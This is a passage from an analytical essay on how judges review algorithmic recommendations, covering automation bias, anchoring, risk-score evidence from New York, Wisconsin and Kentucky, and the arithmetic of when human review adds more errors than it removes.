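The distinction is useful because it stops a signature from counting as proof of involvement. But it offers no way to tell which column of the table a given judge belongs in. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge that a person can be more or less in the loop, and that they set such degrees aside for simplicity. But one needs to know the degree when a judge has full authority to disagree and almost never does. A similar problem arises in European data protection law when applying it requires identifying decisions that are "solely automated".

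### Measuring the program's influence

Suppose a program recommends granting or refusing each of 100 default judgment requests, and the judge rules as it recommends in 95 of them. A critic will say the judge is rubber-stamping the recommendations, and the court will reply that the judge agrees with them because they are right, but the 95 matches are consistent with both explanations.

To choose between them, one needs to know what the judge would have done if she had not seen the output. Perhaps she would have reached the same answer as the program in 95 cases anyway. Then its net influence is nil. Perhaps she would have matched it in only 70. In that case seeing the output raised her agreement by 25 percentage points. Influence in this sense can be defined as

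influence = agreement rate with the output shown − agreement rate with the output withheld

which gives 95 − 95 = 0 for the first judge and 95 − 70 = 25 for the second.

Deciding alone, the second judge would have disagreed with the program in 30 cases, but after seeing its output she disagreed in only five. If the output never led her to reject an answer she would otherwise have shared, she deferred in 25 of those 30 cases. Yet the court's logs would be identical for both judges, with 100 recommendations, 95 matches and five overrides. Logs of how long each file stayed open would help a little, but a judge may be quick because she is deferring or because the case is easy.

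Formal rules do not distinguish the two judges either. Nink would allow decision support in German courts if its suggestions are not binding and judges do not adopt them automatically. Both judges meet these conditions, since the program does not bind them and they sometimes override it. A research project at the University of Münster is based on the concern that opaque recommendations endanger the courts' monopoly on deciding when they largely shape rulings. The second judge is much closer to that danger than the first, but the only evidence of this is in the cases where she did not see the program's output.

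It takes an experiment to measure how often judges would agree with the program without seeing its recommendation. The program runs on every file and stores its recommendation, but a random draw determines whether the judge sees it. Because the assignment is random, the two groups of files are equally difficult on average, so any difference in agreement can be attributed to seeing the recommendation. Researchers in Wisconsin used this kind of random assignment to study a pretrial risk score.

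Easier ways of measuring the program's influence are unreliable. Asking the judge assumes she knows what influenced her, which the experiments on written reasons put in doubt. Comparing this year's rulings with those from before the program arrived mixes its effect with that of every other change in the law, the staff and the cases. Letting the judge choose when to look at the program's output is worse, because it can make a positive effect look negative. Suppose she agrees with the program 98% of the time in easy cases, whether or not she sees its output, and that seeing it raises her agreement in hard cases from 60% to 80%. If she looks only in the hard cases, the records will show 80% agreement when she looks and 98% when she doesn't. The program will appear to lower her agreement by 18 percentage points, when it actually raised it by 20 in the cases where she looked.

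A court could also have the judge record her own answer before seeing the program's. That would measure how often she changes an answer she has already committed to. The program's output may well influence her more often when she sees it before forming her own answer.

Even a proper experiment can measure the program's influence only approximately. With 100 files in each group, chance could easily move the measured 25 points by about 10 in either direction, and a result of zero would be compatible with a true influence of about six points either way. The measure is also a net figure. A judge who agreed with the program in 95% of cases in both conditions might have switched towards it in five cases and away from it in five others, so a result of "nil" is compatible with up to ten changed rulings in 100. The experiment also cannot show whether the program changed the ruling in Ortega's case.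 Her judge either saw the output or did not, and nobody can observe the ruling the judge would have made in the other condition. The measure describes how a judge works across many cases, and it does not show whether the program moved her towards right answers or wrong ones.

### Effects that reach every case

The larger problem is that an experiment measures only the influence of the information it withholds. Suppose the Los Angeles court hides the "Satisfied" and "Not Satisfied" labels in half the files, but a program summarises all of them. Ortega's summary omits the January payment. A judge who sees the label grants the request, and so does a judge who doesn't, because both have read about a payment in March. If the other files are similar, agreement will be high in both groups and the measured influence of the labels will be close to zero. The comparison cannot detect that the program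 determined which facts the judges read in every case, because both groups received the same summaries.

The court could withhold the summary at random too. Someone would then have to read the 55 pages, and the result would depend on how much time that reader had. Four minutes with the full file might lead to more missed payments than the summary does. The experiment would still be worth running, but it would compare the program with a hurried reader rather than an ideal judge.

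Sorting is harder to detect. If a program receives 1,000 requests, finishes 900 as routine and sends the other 100 to a judge, an experiment on those 100 might find that she ignores its recommendations completely. That would show she was independent, but only for a tenth of the docket. The experiment would leave out the other 900 people, probably including Ortega. To include them, the court would have to send some of the "routine" files to a judge at random.

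Hiding the program's output from some judges also can't measure the effect of the designers' choices, for a similar reason. If all the judges have come to think of risk as the chance of an arrest, hiding a risk score from some of them doesn't show how the decision to predict arrests affected their rulings. Judges may also learn from the program. A judge who sees recommendations in half of her files for a year may start to count any credit as a payment, as the program does, and do the same in the other half. Her rates of agreement with the program in the two halves would then move closer together, so its measured influence would fall even though its real influence had spread to all of her cases. Randomly choosing which courts get the program would detect more of this influence.

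## What goes wrong where machine output meets human judgement?

Hiding a program's output from some judges can show how often it changes their rulings, but not whether it improves them. That depends on whether judges accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Crootof groups the ways this can fail into three types. Overtrust means accepting a program's conclusion even against contrary evidence or when the result is obviously unfair. Undertrust means being unwilling to accept its conclusions. Interface design errors are faults in how information passes between the program and the person, and they have often encouraged overtrust.

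Experimenters measure reliance rather than trust, because trust is an attitude and they can only observe what people do. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a wrong output that the person would have got right alone. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output that would have improved the decision. Green (2022) explains in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that automation bias can lead to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the program raised no alert. If the program wrongly marks Ortega's time limit as "Satisfied" and the reviewer agrees, she commits an error of commission. If Harrow's papers leave out an earlier owner of the debt and she misses the gap because nothing on her screen points to it, that is an error of omission.

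Even after a disaster, it can be hard to tell overtrust from undertrust. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Crootof cites an account of how overtrust in the ship's systems contributed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the same event as an example of undertrust. They write that the combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its answer. If analysts disagree about a case that investigators have studied for decades, someone reading one wrong ruling has little hope of telling whether the judge trusted the program too much or too little.

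### From "is detention necessary?" to a red label

Before a judge can decide whether to trust an output, someone has to turn a legal question into something a program can compute, then turn the result into something the judge can read quickly. A hypothetical county's pretrial tool, with invented numbers, works as follows.

| Stage | Example | What this step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Is it necessary to detain this man before trial? | |
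| Predicted event | He misses a hearing if released | Whether a milder measure would work, and whether he would flee or just oversleep |
| Probability | 22% | Why he is at risk, since two men can reach 22% for different reasons |
| Grade | 4 out of 6 | How much riskier a 4 is than a 3 |
| Coloured label | Red, "high risk" | How close he was to the next colour down |

The most important loss comes at the first step. Judging necessity means comparing detention with the alternatives, but the prediction covers only one of those alternatives. Suppose Reed and Cole each have a 22% chance of missing court. A text message the day before would cut Reed's chance to 8% but not change Cole's. Detaining Reed is hardly necessary, yet both men get the same red label.

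The probability is the most informative output in the table, but it may not match how often people actually miss court. If a program is well calibrated, about 22% of the released people it rates at 22% will do so. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few studies that test such programs report how well calibrated they are.

A judge could restore what the steps dropped, since she still has the whole case in front of her, but the evidence suggests that people don't fully do this. Green reports that in simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk assessment gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations, and that people do so without realising it. If that is right, a judge can disagree with the label and still be influenced by it, because she is now debating how risky Reed is instead of the legal question of whether he needs to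 be in jail.

Work that Crootof cites found that poor interfaces contributed to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Crootof points out that judges have an advantage over pilots and plant operators because they can pause a hearing when they don't understand an output. But they will only pause if they notice a problem, and they may not notice one when the output is a red label that looks clear.

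### Counting the same fact twice

A judge sees and hears things in court that no program's data include, which is one of the best reasons for combining a judge's assessment with a program's estimate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, child welfare staff overrode many of a screening program's errors, according to an evaluation that Green cites. But to combine the assessment and the estimate properly, a judge has to know which facts the estimate already includes.

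Suppose one in five released defendants misses court, so the odds are 1 to 4, and a past missed hearing doubles those odds. (These numbers are invented too.) A man with a missed hearing then has odds of 2 to 4, or a 33% chance of missing court, and the program reports 33%. The judge notices the missed hearing in his file and doubles the odds again, making them 4 to 4, or a 50% chance. The missed hearing is relevant and she gives it the right weight, but the program had already counted it, so her estimate is 50% when it should be 33%.

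The same thing can happen with excuses. The Public Safety Assessment already disregards a hearing that a defendant missed while in jail, so a judge who lowers her estimate for that reason gives him credit twice. If he missed the hearing for a good reason that nobody recorded, she ought to lower her estimate, but she may assume that staff have already made the adjustment. A report that lists the facts behind the score makes it easier to avoid giving credit twice, but it helps with the unrecorded excuse only if the judge also knows the scoring rules.

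The program receives no information about what the judge has noticed, so it cannot adjust its estimate to hers. Some of what only she can see is also misleading. Remorse may tell her something useful, but in a courtroom she has to judge it largely from demeanour, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat as a possible source of noise. If she overrides a score because the defendant seemed sorry, she may be correcting the program or adding an error of her own, and she won't be able to feel the difference.

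### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull that a first figure or draft exerts on a later judgement. Researchers often measure it as the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a judge first puts a defendant's risk at 20%, sees a score of 40% and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the score, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 that she adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with a program's help moved about 54%.

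Giving advice a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway towards it, is generally sensible if the advice is honest and independent of one's own view. But people also give weight to bad advice, and a judge who sees the score first may never form an independent estimate to compare it with.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a program's estimates beside the images. In each round they had a time limit for half of the images. The program improved their performance overall, but experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. The program's figure had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own earlier figure, and more influence under time pressure. Time pressure also made the errors from these switches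 larger, but not more common.

The experts never repeated the task without the program, so some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same image. The task is also closer to setting a sum of money or the length of a sentence than to deciding whether Harrow met the time limit. Still, the Los Angeles staff attorneys normally work under time pressure.

### Watching for rare mistakes

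Someone who reviews a good program's output will usually agree with it, which prepares her badly for the cases where she shouldn't. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on monitoring, which has found that people detect a signal less often as it becomes rarer and as they spend longer watching for it. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that people make more automation-bias errors with a program that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a program therefore tends to reduce the share of its remaining errors that a reviewer catches.

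Reviewers need more than attention to catch errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, points out that the signs of an error must be available to the reviewer in time, and that she must then notice them and interpret them correctly. If Ortega's card statement isn't on the screen, even the most alert reviewer will miss the January payment. Even with the statement on screen, she still has to recognise the March credit as a reversed fee.

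The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when they had favourable attitudes to AI and when a correction took extra work. In Ortega's case, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing means opening the statement, finding two entries and working out what they are.

In the interviews behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some users of AI tools had deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, but others had checked less without realising it at the time. Some also described staying busy with a tool for a long time without thinking about what it produced. Counts of clicks or minutes would therefore give a court weak evidence that anyone had reviewed the output.

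Training might help, but the evidence is mixed. According to Green, automation bias has persisted even when people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output. Kahn and colleagues, however, found that 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, had better-calibrated trust than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then decided whether to change their answers. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, but the researchers acknowledge they cannot prove that this made the difference.

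Accountability could make judges either more or less likely to defer to a machine's recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which being accountable to others reduced automation bias, and suggests that this matters for judges, who are highly visible and sometimes elected. But Crootof warns that if judges face more criticism for departing from a recommendation than for following it, they will have a reason to follow it. A judge who releases a man despite a high-risk label, then reads about his next arrest in the newspaper, will probably soon become more reluctant to depart from recommendations.

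### Accepting the advice one already agrees with

Distrusting a program is sometimes right. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missile launches was a malfunction, and Crootof notes that he probably prevented a nuclear war. Undertrust leads to worse decisions when the program is better than the person who rejects its advice. It can develop from experience. In alert fatigue, for example, a program raises so many false alarms that people start to ignore the true ones.

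Judges are unlikely to trust a program equally in every case, and Crootof thinks this could make a court less predictable than it was without the program. A judge who follows the program's score in some cases and ignores it in others adds a new source of variation to her decisions.

This inconsistency is worse when it is biased. People may examine an output only when it conflicts with what they already believe. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of research on combining human and machine judgement, reports that people who judge the fairness of a program's decisions check less when they feel some affinity with the case. In experiments that Green reviews, people also showed racial bias in how they used an algorithm's advice.

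Selective checking can reduce a program's errors while making them lopsided. Suppose a program wrongly recommends release in 20 cases and detention in another 20. A judge who tends to favour detention examines the release recommendations closely and catches 16 of those 20 errors. She catches only 4 of the wrong detention recommendations because they look right to her. The total falls from 40 errors to 20, so her review looks successful. But wrongful detentions now make up 16 of the remaining 20 errors, up from half of the original 40, even though she added no new ones. The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on the judge being careless, since she corrected half of the program's errors.

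### Losing the ability to check

People who rely on human review assume that the reviewer could do the work herself. According to an article that Crootof cites, pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots took over much of the flying. Green adds an older point from automation research, that the parts of a job left to people can become harder once a machine does the rest. A reviewer who used to read whole files would have had some idea of what a normal card statement looks like, but one who sees only the passages the program selects has to judge the odd entry without having seen the ordinary ones.

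A person's judgement may also drift towards the program's. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which people reproduced a program's biases in later decisions they made without it. A judge could likewise pick up the habit of counting reversed fees as payments.

There is less evidence on skill loss than on over-reliance, because most experiments end long before anyone could lose a skill. It is also unclear how much of the evidence from flying applies to law. A pilot's skills include fast physical routines, whereas a judge can look up a statute she has forgotten. But a judge could also lose the habit of questioning details such as a $29 credit, and she can't recover that by looking something up.

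### Explanations that persuade without helping

Having a program explain itself may not help reviewers tell when it is wrong. According to Green, explanations can lead people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations are wrong, or when the explanations have no basis in how the program works. In one experiment he cites, making a program's workings transparent made people worse at detecting its errors.

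In Ortega's case, a program could truthfully explain that the file shows a credit in March and that Harrow filed within four years of it. A reviewer who finds that both points match the file may feel that she has checked the conclusion too. The January line would help her, but the explanation doesn't need to include it. A link to the statement is therefore more useful to her than a better-written explanation.

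Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that neither a program's explanations nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to how well people performed with it. But Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and suspected that participants had never had a chance to learn when the program was reliable. The typical experiment had 30 trials in one session and never told participants the right answers.

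The measure of performance was Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. A positive value here means that people using the program did better than either the people or the program alone. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, g was −0.31. With both it was 0.30, although that estimate comes from only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible for the difference in g.

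If Berger and colleagues are right, courts are a difficult place to use explanations. A judge gets no feedback on her predictions about the people she detains. There is a right answer to whether Harrow filed in time, but the judge would learn of a mistake only if somebody challenged the ruling, and Ortega has not responded to anything so far.

### Does a person with a program do better than either alone?

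All these failures could be real and still be small compared with the help that programs give. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that allow this comparison. Each experiment tested people alone, the program alone, and people with the program.

On average, people using a program did better than people without one (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect). But they did worse than either the people or the program alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

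The averages hide a large difference between tasks. When people had to choose among fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19), though there were too few results to rule out zero. Whether the people or the program performed better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when the people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the program alone when the program was better (g = −0.54).

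In one set of experiments, a program was right 73% of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the program's help, which was still worse than the program alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the program. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the program, which would mean that human review works best on tasks people already do well.

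A more recent paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found that seeing a model's answers helped people mainly when the model was right. It examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, where a person's correction would have been most valuable, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance.

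Programs have improved a great deal since 2023, but a newer analysis found the same overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Unlike the 2024 analysis, this one found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. Results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which only three of the earlier experiments had tested. AI agents did the searching, reading and coding, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the finer distinctions need confirmation. The main result is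 more credible because it matches the earlier analysis, which was done by hand.

The relevant comparison depends on whether the law requires a judge to decide. If it does, the question is whether the judge does better with the program than without it, and the pooled evidence on this is encouraging. If a program could lawfully act alone and a court is considering whether to add a reviewer, as it might with unopposed payment orders, the relevant comparison is between the two together and whichever of them does better alone. In both analyses the results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular court. Neither analysis can replace evidence from judges.

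### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can do harm even if she is attentive and catches many of the program's mistakes, because she will also overturn some outputs that were right. Whether review helps depends on three quantities. Let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. In N cases she removes N × c × e errors and adds N × f × (1 − e). Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

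c × e > f × (1 − e)

The table applies this to two programs, with invented numbers. The better program's errors have a lower catch rate because people are worse at noticing rare errors.

| Per 1,000 cases | Program wrong in 4% of cases (c = 60%, f = 2%) | Program wrong in 1% of cases (c = 40%, f = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 40 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 24 | 4 |
| Errors she misses | 16 | 6 |
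| Correct outputs she overturns | about 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | about 35 | about 26 |

Review removes about five of the weaker program's errors on balance, but the same kind of review more than doubles the better program's errors. The reviewer still leaves 98% of the better program's correct outputs alone, but there are so many of them that the 2% she changes outnumber all the program's mistakes.

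Even if she caught all 10 of the better program's errors, she would still overturn about 20 correct outputs and leave the court worse off than with no review. If she caught 40% of the errors, she could overturn no more than about 1 correct output in 250 and still break even.

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical can backfire for a related reason. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people pick out signals from noise, distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs and how suspicious she must be before she objects. Telling her to be sceptical changes only her threshold for objecting, so she catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs. Suppose she now catches 80% of the weaker program's errors but overturns 5% of its correct outputs. She misses 8 errors and creates 48, a total of 56, compared with 40 if nobody had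 reviewed the program. To catch more errors while overturning fewer correct outputs, she needs something that helps her tell them apart, such as more time or the card statement on her screen.

The arithmetic counts all errors as equally bad, but in law they rarely are. With the better program, the reviewer corrects 4 errors and creates about 20, so review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are more than about five times as harmful as those she creates. That might be true in debt cases. If she wrongly refuses a valid request, Harrow may be able to apply again with better papers, whereas a wrongful default judgment leaves Ortega owing $2,350 on a claim that the court should have refused.

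## Do judges follow risk scores, and do their decisions improve?

There is more evidence from real judges on risk scores than on any other decision aid, because courts have used these scores for decades and researchers can count missed hearings and new arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort this research under three questions: whether the tool predicts the event, whether it predicts better than the judge, and whether the judge decides better after seeing its result.

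A risk score can be more accurate than a judge and still not improve her decisions. Suppose a score picks out the riskier of two defendants 70% of the time. It has some predictive value, but a judge who is right 75% of the time is more accurate. If she is right only 65% of the time, the score is more accurate, but her decisions won't improve if she ignores it or follows it mainly when it is wrong. A score that is less accurate than she is overall might still help her if it includes a fact she tends to overlook.

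### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually answer the first question with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen defendant who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. They included the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. AUCs for sentencing tools ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Plain accuracy would be a worse measure than AUC because, if fewer than 5% of defendants commit a new offence, a useless program that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time.

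The scores do predict, but at an AUC of 0.7 they misrank three in ten pairs in which only one person has the predicted outcome. Most studies also check the scores against arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crime. Missed court dates are a more reliable test. More advanced methods have not clearly done better, perhaps because they have so few inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one deployed tool that uses modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

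### Nobody sees what a detained person would have done

It is harder to tell whether judges' decisions improve than whether judges follow the scores, because nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Judges may detain people for reasons outside the record, so released people with the same record may not show how detained people would have behaved. For example, two men have identical records, but one mentions at his hearing that he is moving abroad next week. The judge detains him and releases the other, who returns to court. An analysis that assumes the detained man would also have returned will count a sensible detention as a mistake.

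*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gets round much of this problem by using cases from New York City, where chance largely determines which judge gets a case and some judges release more people than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. An algorithm then picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The court knows how the remaining 80 behaved because she released them all. If 12 of them missed court, against 15 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge at the same release rate. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed, the researchers could only try a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

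"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", a study of bail decisions, estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here meant mainly missed court dates. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those at 48%. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk people with a minor charge tended to go free. When strict judges jailed more people, they drew them from across the range of predicted risk instead of choosing the riskiest remaining defendants.

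A program that the researchers trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges themselves. Such a program keeps a judge's usual habits but drops much of the day-to-day variation, so its better performance suggests that inconsistency was part of the problem.

A second problem is that judges often weigh aims other than prediction, such as retribution, but bail decisions in New York largely avoid this. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes release decisions there as based on whether the defendant would fail to appear, which it calls enormously difficult for anyone to predict. In separate work on the city, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk, Courthouse News reported. Replacing judges with an algorithm in the cases where they erred systematically was a clear improvement,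 but whether replacing them in every case was better depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct.

Laboratory comparisons are less useful. Laypeople who predict reoffending from short descriptions sometimes match the algorithm and sometimes do worse. They did well in one prominent study, but they learned after each case whether they had been right, and judges don't get that feedback. The descriptions also contained only relevant facts, which a real judge has to find among police reports and victim statements.

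The New York result comes from a simulation in which no judge saw the algorithm's output. It is good evidence on the second question but no evidence on the third.

### The Wisconsin trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a test of the third question in Dane County, Wisconsin, and describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a payment. The researchers had Public Safety Assessment scores for every defendant, and a local formula turned the scores into a recommendation. A random draw decided whether the judge saw the scores and the recommendation.

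*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. Judges agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they had seen it and 69.9% when they had not, so seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, give or take 4. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but that figure overstates its influence because judges often agreed with the recommendation without having seen it.

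The counts in the paper also allow a closer look at which decisions moved.

| Share of cases in which the judge set cash bail | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| When the program recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| When the program recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Seeing the recommendation slightly changed who had to post cash, and hardly changed how many people did.

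Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether judges required cash bail from the right people, but the random draw makes it possible to compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants (the numbers are invented), and H of them would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows H, but because of the draw it is about the same in both groups. Without the score, judges give 750 people signature bonds and 600 of them behave well, so H − 600 people get cash bail needlessly. With the score, judges again give 750 people signature bonds but 610 of them behave well, so H − 610 people get cash bail needlessly. That is 10 fewer people, whatever H is. The number of released people who get into trouble also falls from 150 to 140, and the court can count them directly.

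In the real data, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judges' overall error rate, or how often they imposed cash bail needlessly or missed a risk. That held for missed hearings, new arrests and new violent arrests, and for men, women, white and non-white defendants. There was also no sign that the recommendation made judges better at knowing when to depart from the program. These results are unsurprising, because judges' agreement with the program rose by only 5.6 points, which left few decisions that could have improved.

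The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result. The same judges also decided cases with and without the score, so any habits they picked up from the program would have narrowed the measured difference. Still, this is the best-designed study of the third question so far, and it found no measurable improvement.

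### Why one algorithm beats judges and another loses to them

The Wisconsin researchers also asked how the program would have done alone. No defendant had his bail set that way, so they could only calculate the best and worst results that were consistent with the data. Even so, the program came out worse than the judges. It would have set cash bail needlessly for substantially more people, and its overall error rate for violent arrests was significantly higher. (Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts.)

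This seems to contradict the New York study. Most of the conflict probably disappears once one allows for the cut-off.

 

Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges at the same release rate, so neither could do better just by being harsher or more lenient. The Wisconsin program instead used a cut-off that reflects the county's resources and tolerance for risk. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%.

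A harsh cut-off can make a good ranking look bad. In this invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released.

| | Given cash bail | Needless bails | Missed risks | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Score, at the county's cut-off | 36 | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Score, at the judge's rate | 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The score ranks these defendants better than the judge does but makes more errors at the county's cut-off. This effect is stronger for rare events such as new violent arrests, which followed about 5% of the Wisconsin cases. If 5 people in 100 would be arrested for violence, a rule that sets cash bail for 36 of the 100 must be wrong about at least 31, however well it ranks them.

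The comparison also depends on how bad a needless bail is relative to a missed risk, so Ben-Michael and colleagues tried counting a needless bail as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad. For missed hearings, judges were clearly preferable to the program once a needless bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed risk. For violent arrests, they were clearly preferable once it counted at least 0.35 times as much. The program was not clearly preferable at any weight tested.

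The New York algorithm was also far more complex than the Public Safety Assessment, but complexity probably explains less of the difference. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that, in another city, a simple points score predicted misconduct about as well as an algorithm of the New York type. The two places being compared also have different judges and defendants, and these data can't separate the effect of those differences from the effect of the cut-off.

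### What a recommendation adds to a score

Kentucky judges released fewer defendants than the state's risk assessment policy recommended. The state has assessed defendants' risk by formula since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new policy required judges to consider the risk level and recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the change, drew attention to the gap between the expected and actual effects of such tools. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

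Risk scores were available before the policy introduced recommendations, which helps researchers separate the effects of the two. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared changes in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with changes for high-risk defendants, who did not. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the policy made them look. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and from this that the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

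The rise can be that large while the release rate increases by only four points because the two figures count different things. A defendant given money bail may pay it and go home. If the judge doesn't require money, that defendant goes home on easier terms, but the release rate stays the same.

Albright argues that a recommendation matters even to a judge who already has the score, because a judge who follows it shares the blame with its designers if the defendant she releases is arrested again. The results fit this explanation but don't prove that judges reason this way. They also mean that the officials who write a county's release matrix may influence judges as much as the people who designed the risk score.

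Virginia's sentencing tool, introduced in 2003, recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that judges often departed from its recommendations and that its influence shrank over time. An offender's age, marital status, employment and race helped to predict the departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black offenders received longer ones, which may reflect bias. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated full compliance, which predicted shorter sentences, fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending. This result is tentative because the simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score.

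Pooled results from 22 observational studies are a little more encouraging. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower when risk assessment was used, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak.

### Which overrides help

Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city where every judge sees a score and a recommendation. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

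To find out whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened had the court released the 85% with the lowest scores:

effect of discretion = misconduct among those the judge released − misconduct among those the score would have released

Misconduct means a missed hearing or a new arrest. A judge who is more lenient than the score but ranks people in the same order gets a result of zero. A positive result means her ranking is worse than the score's.

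The second term includes some people whom the judge detained, so the selective labels problem arises again. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could plot each judge's release rate against misconduct among the people she released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%.

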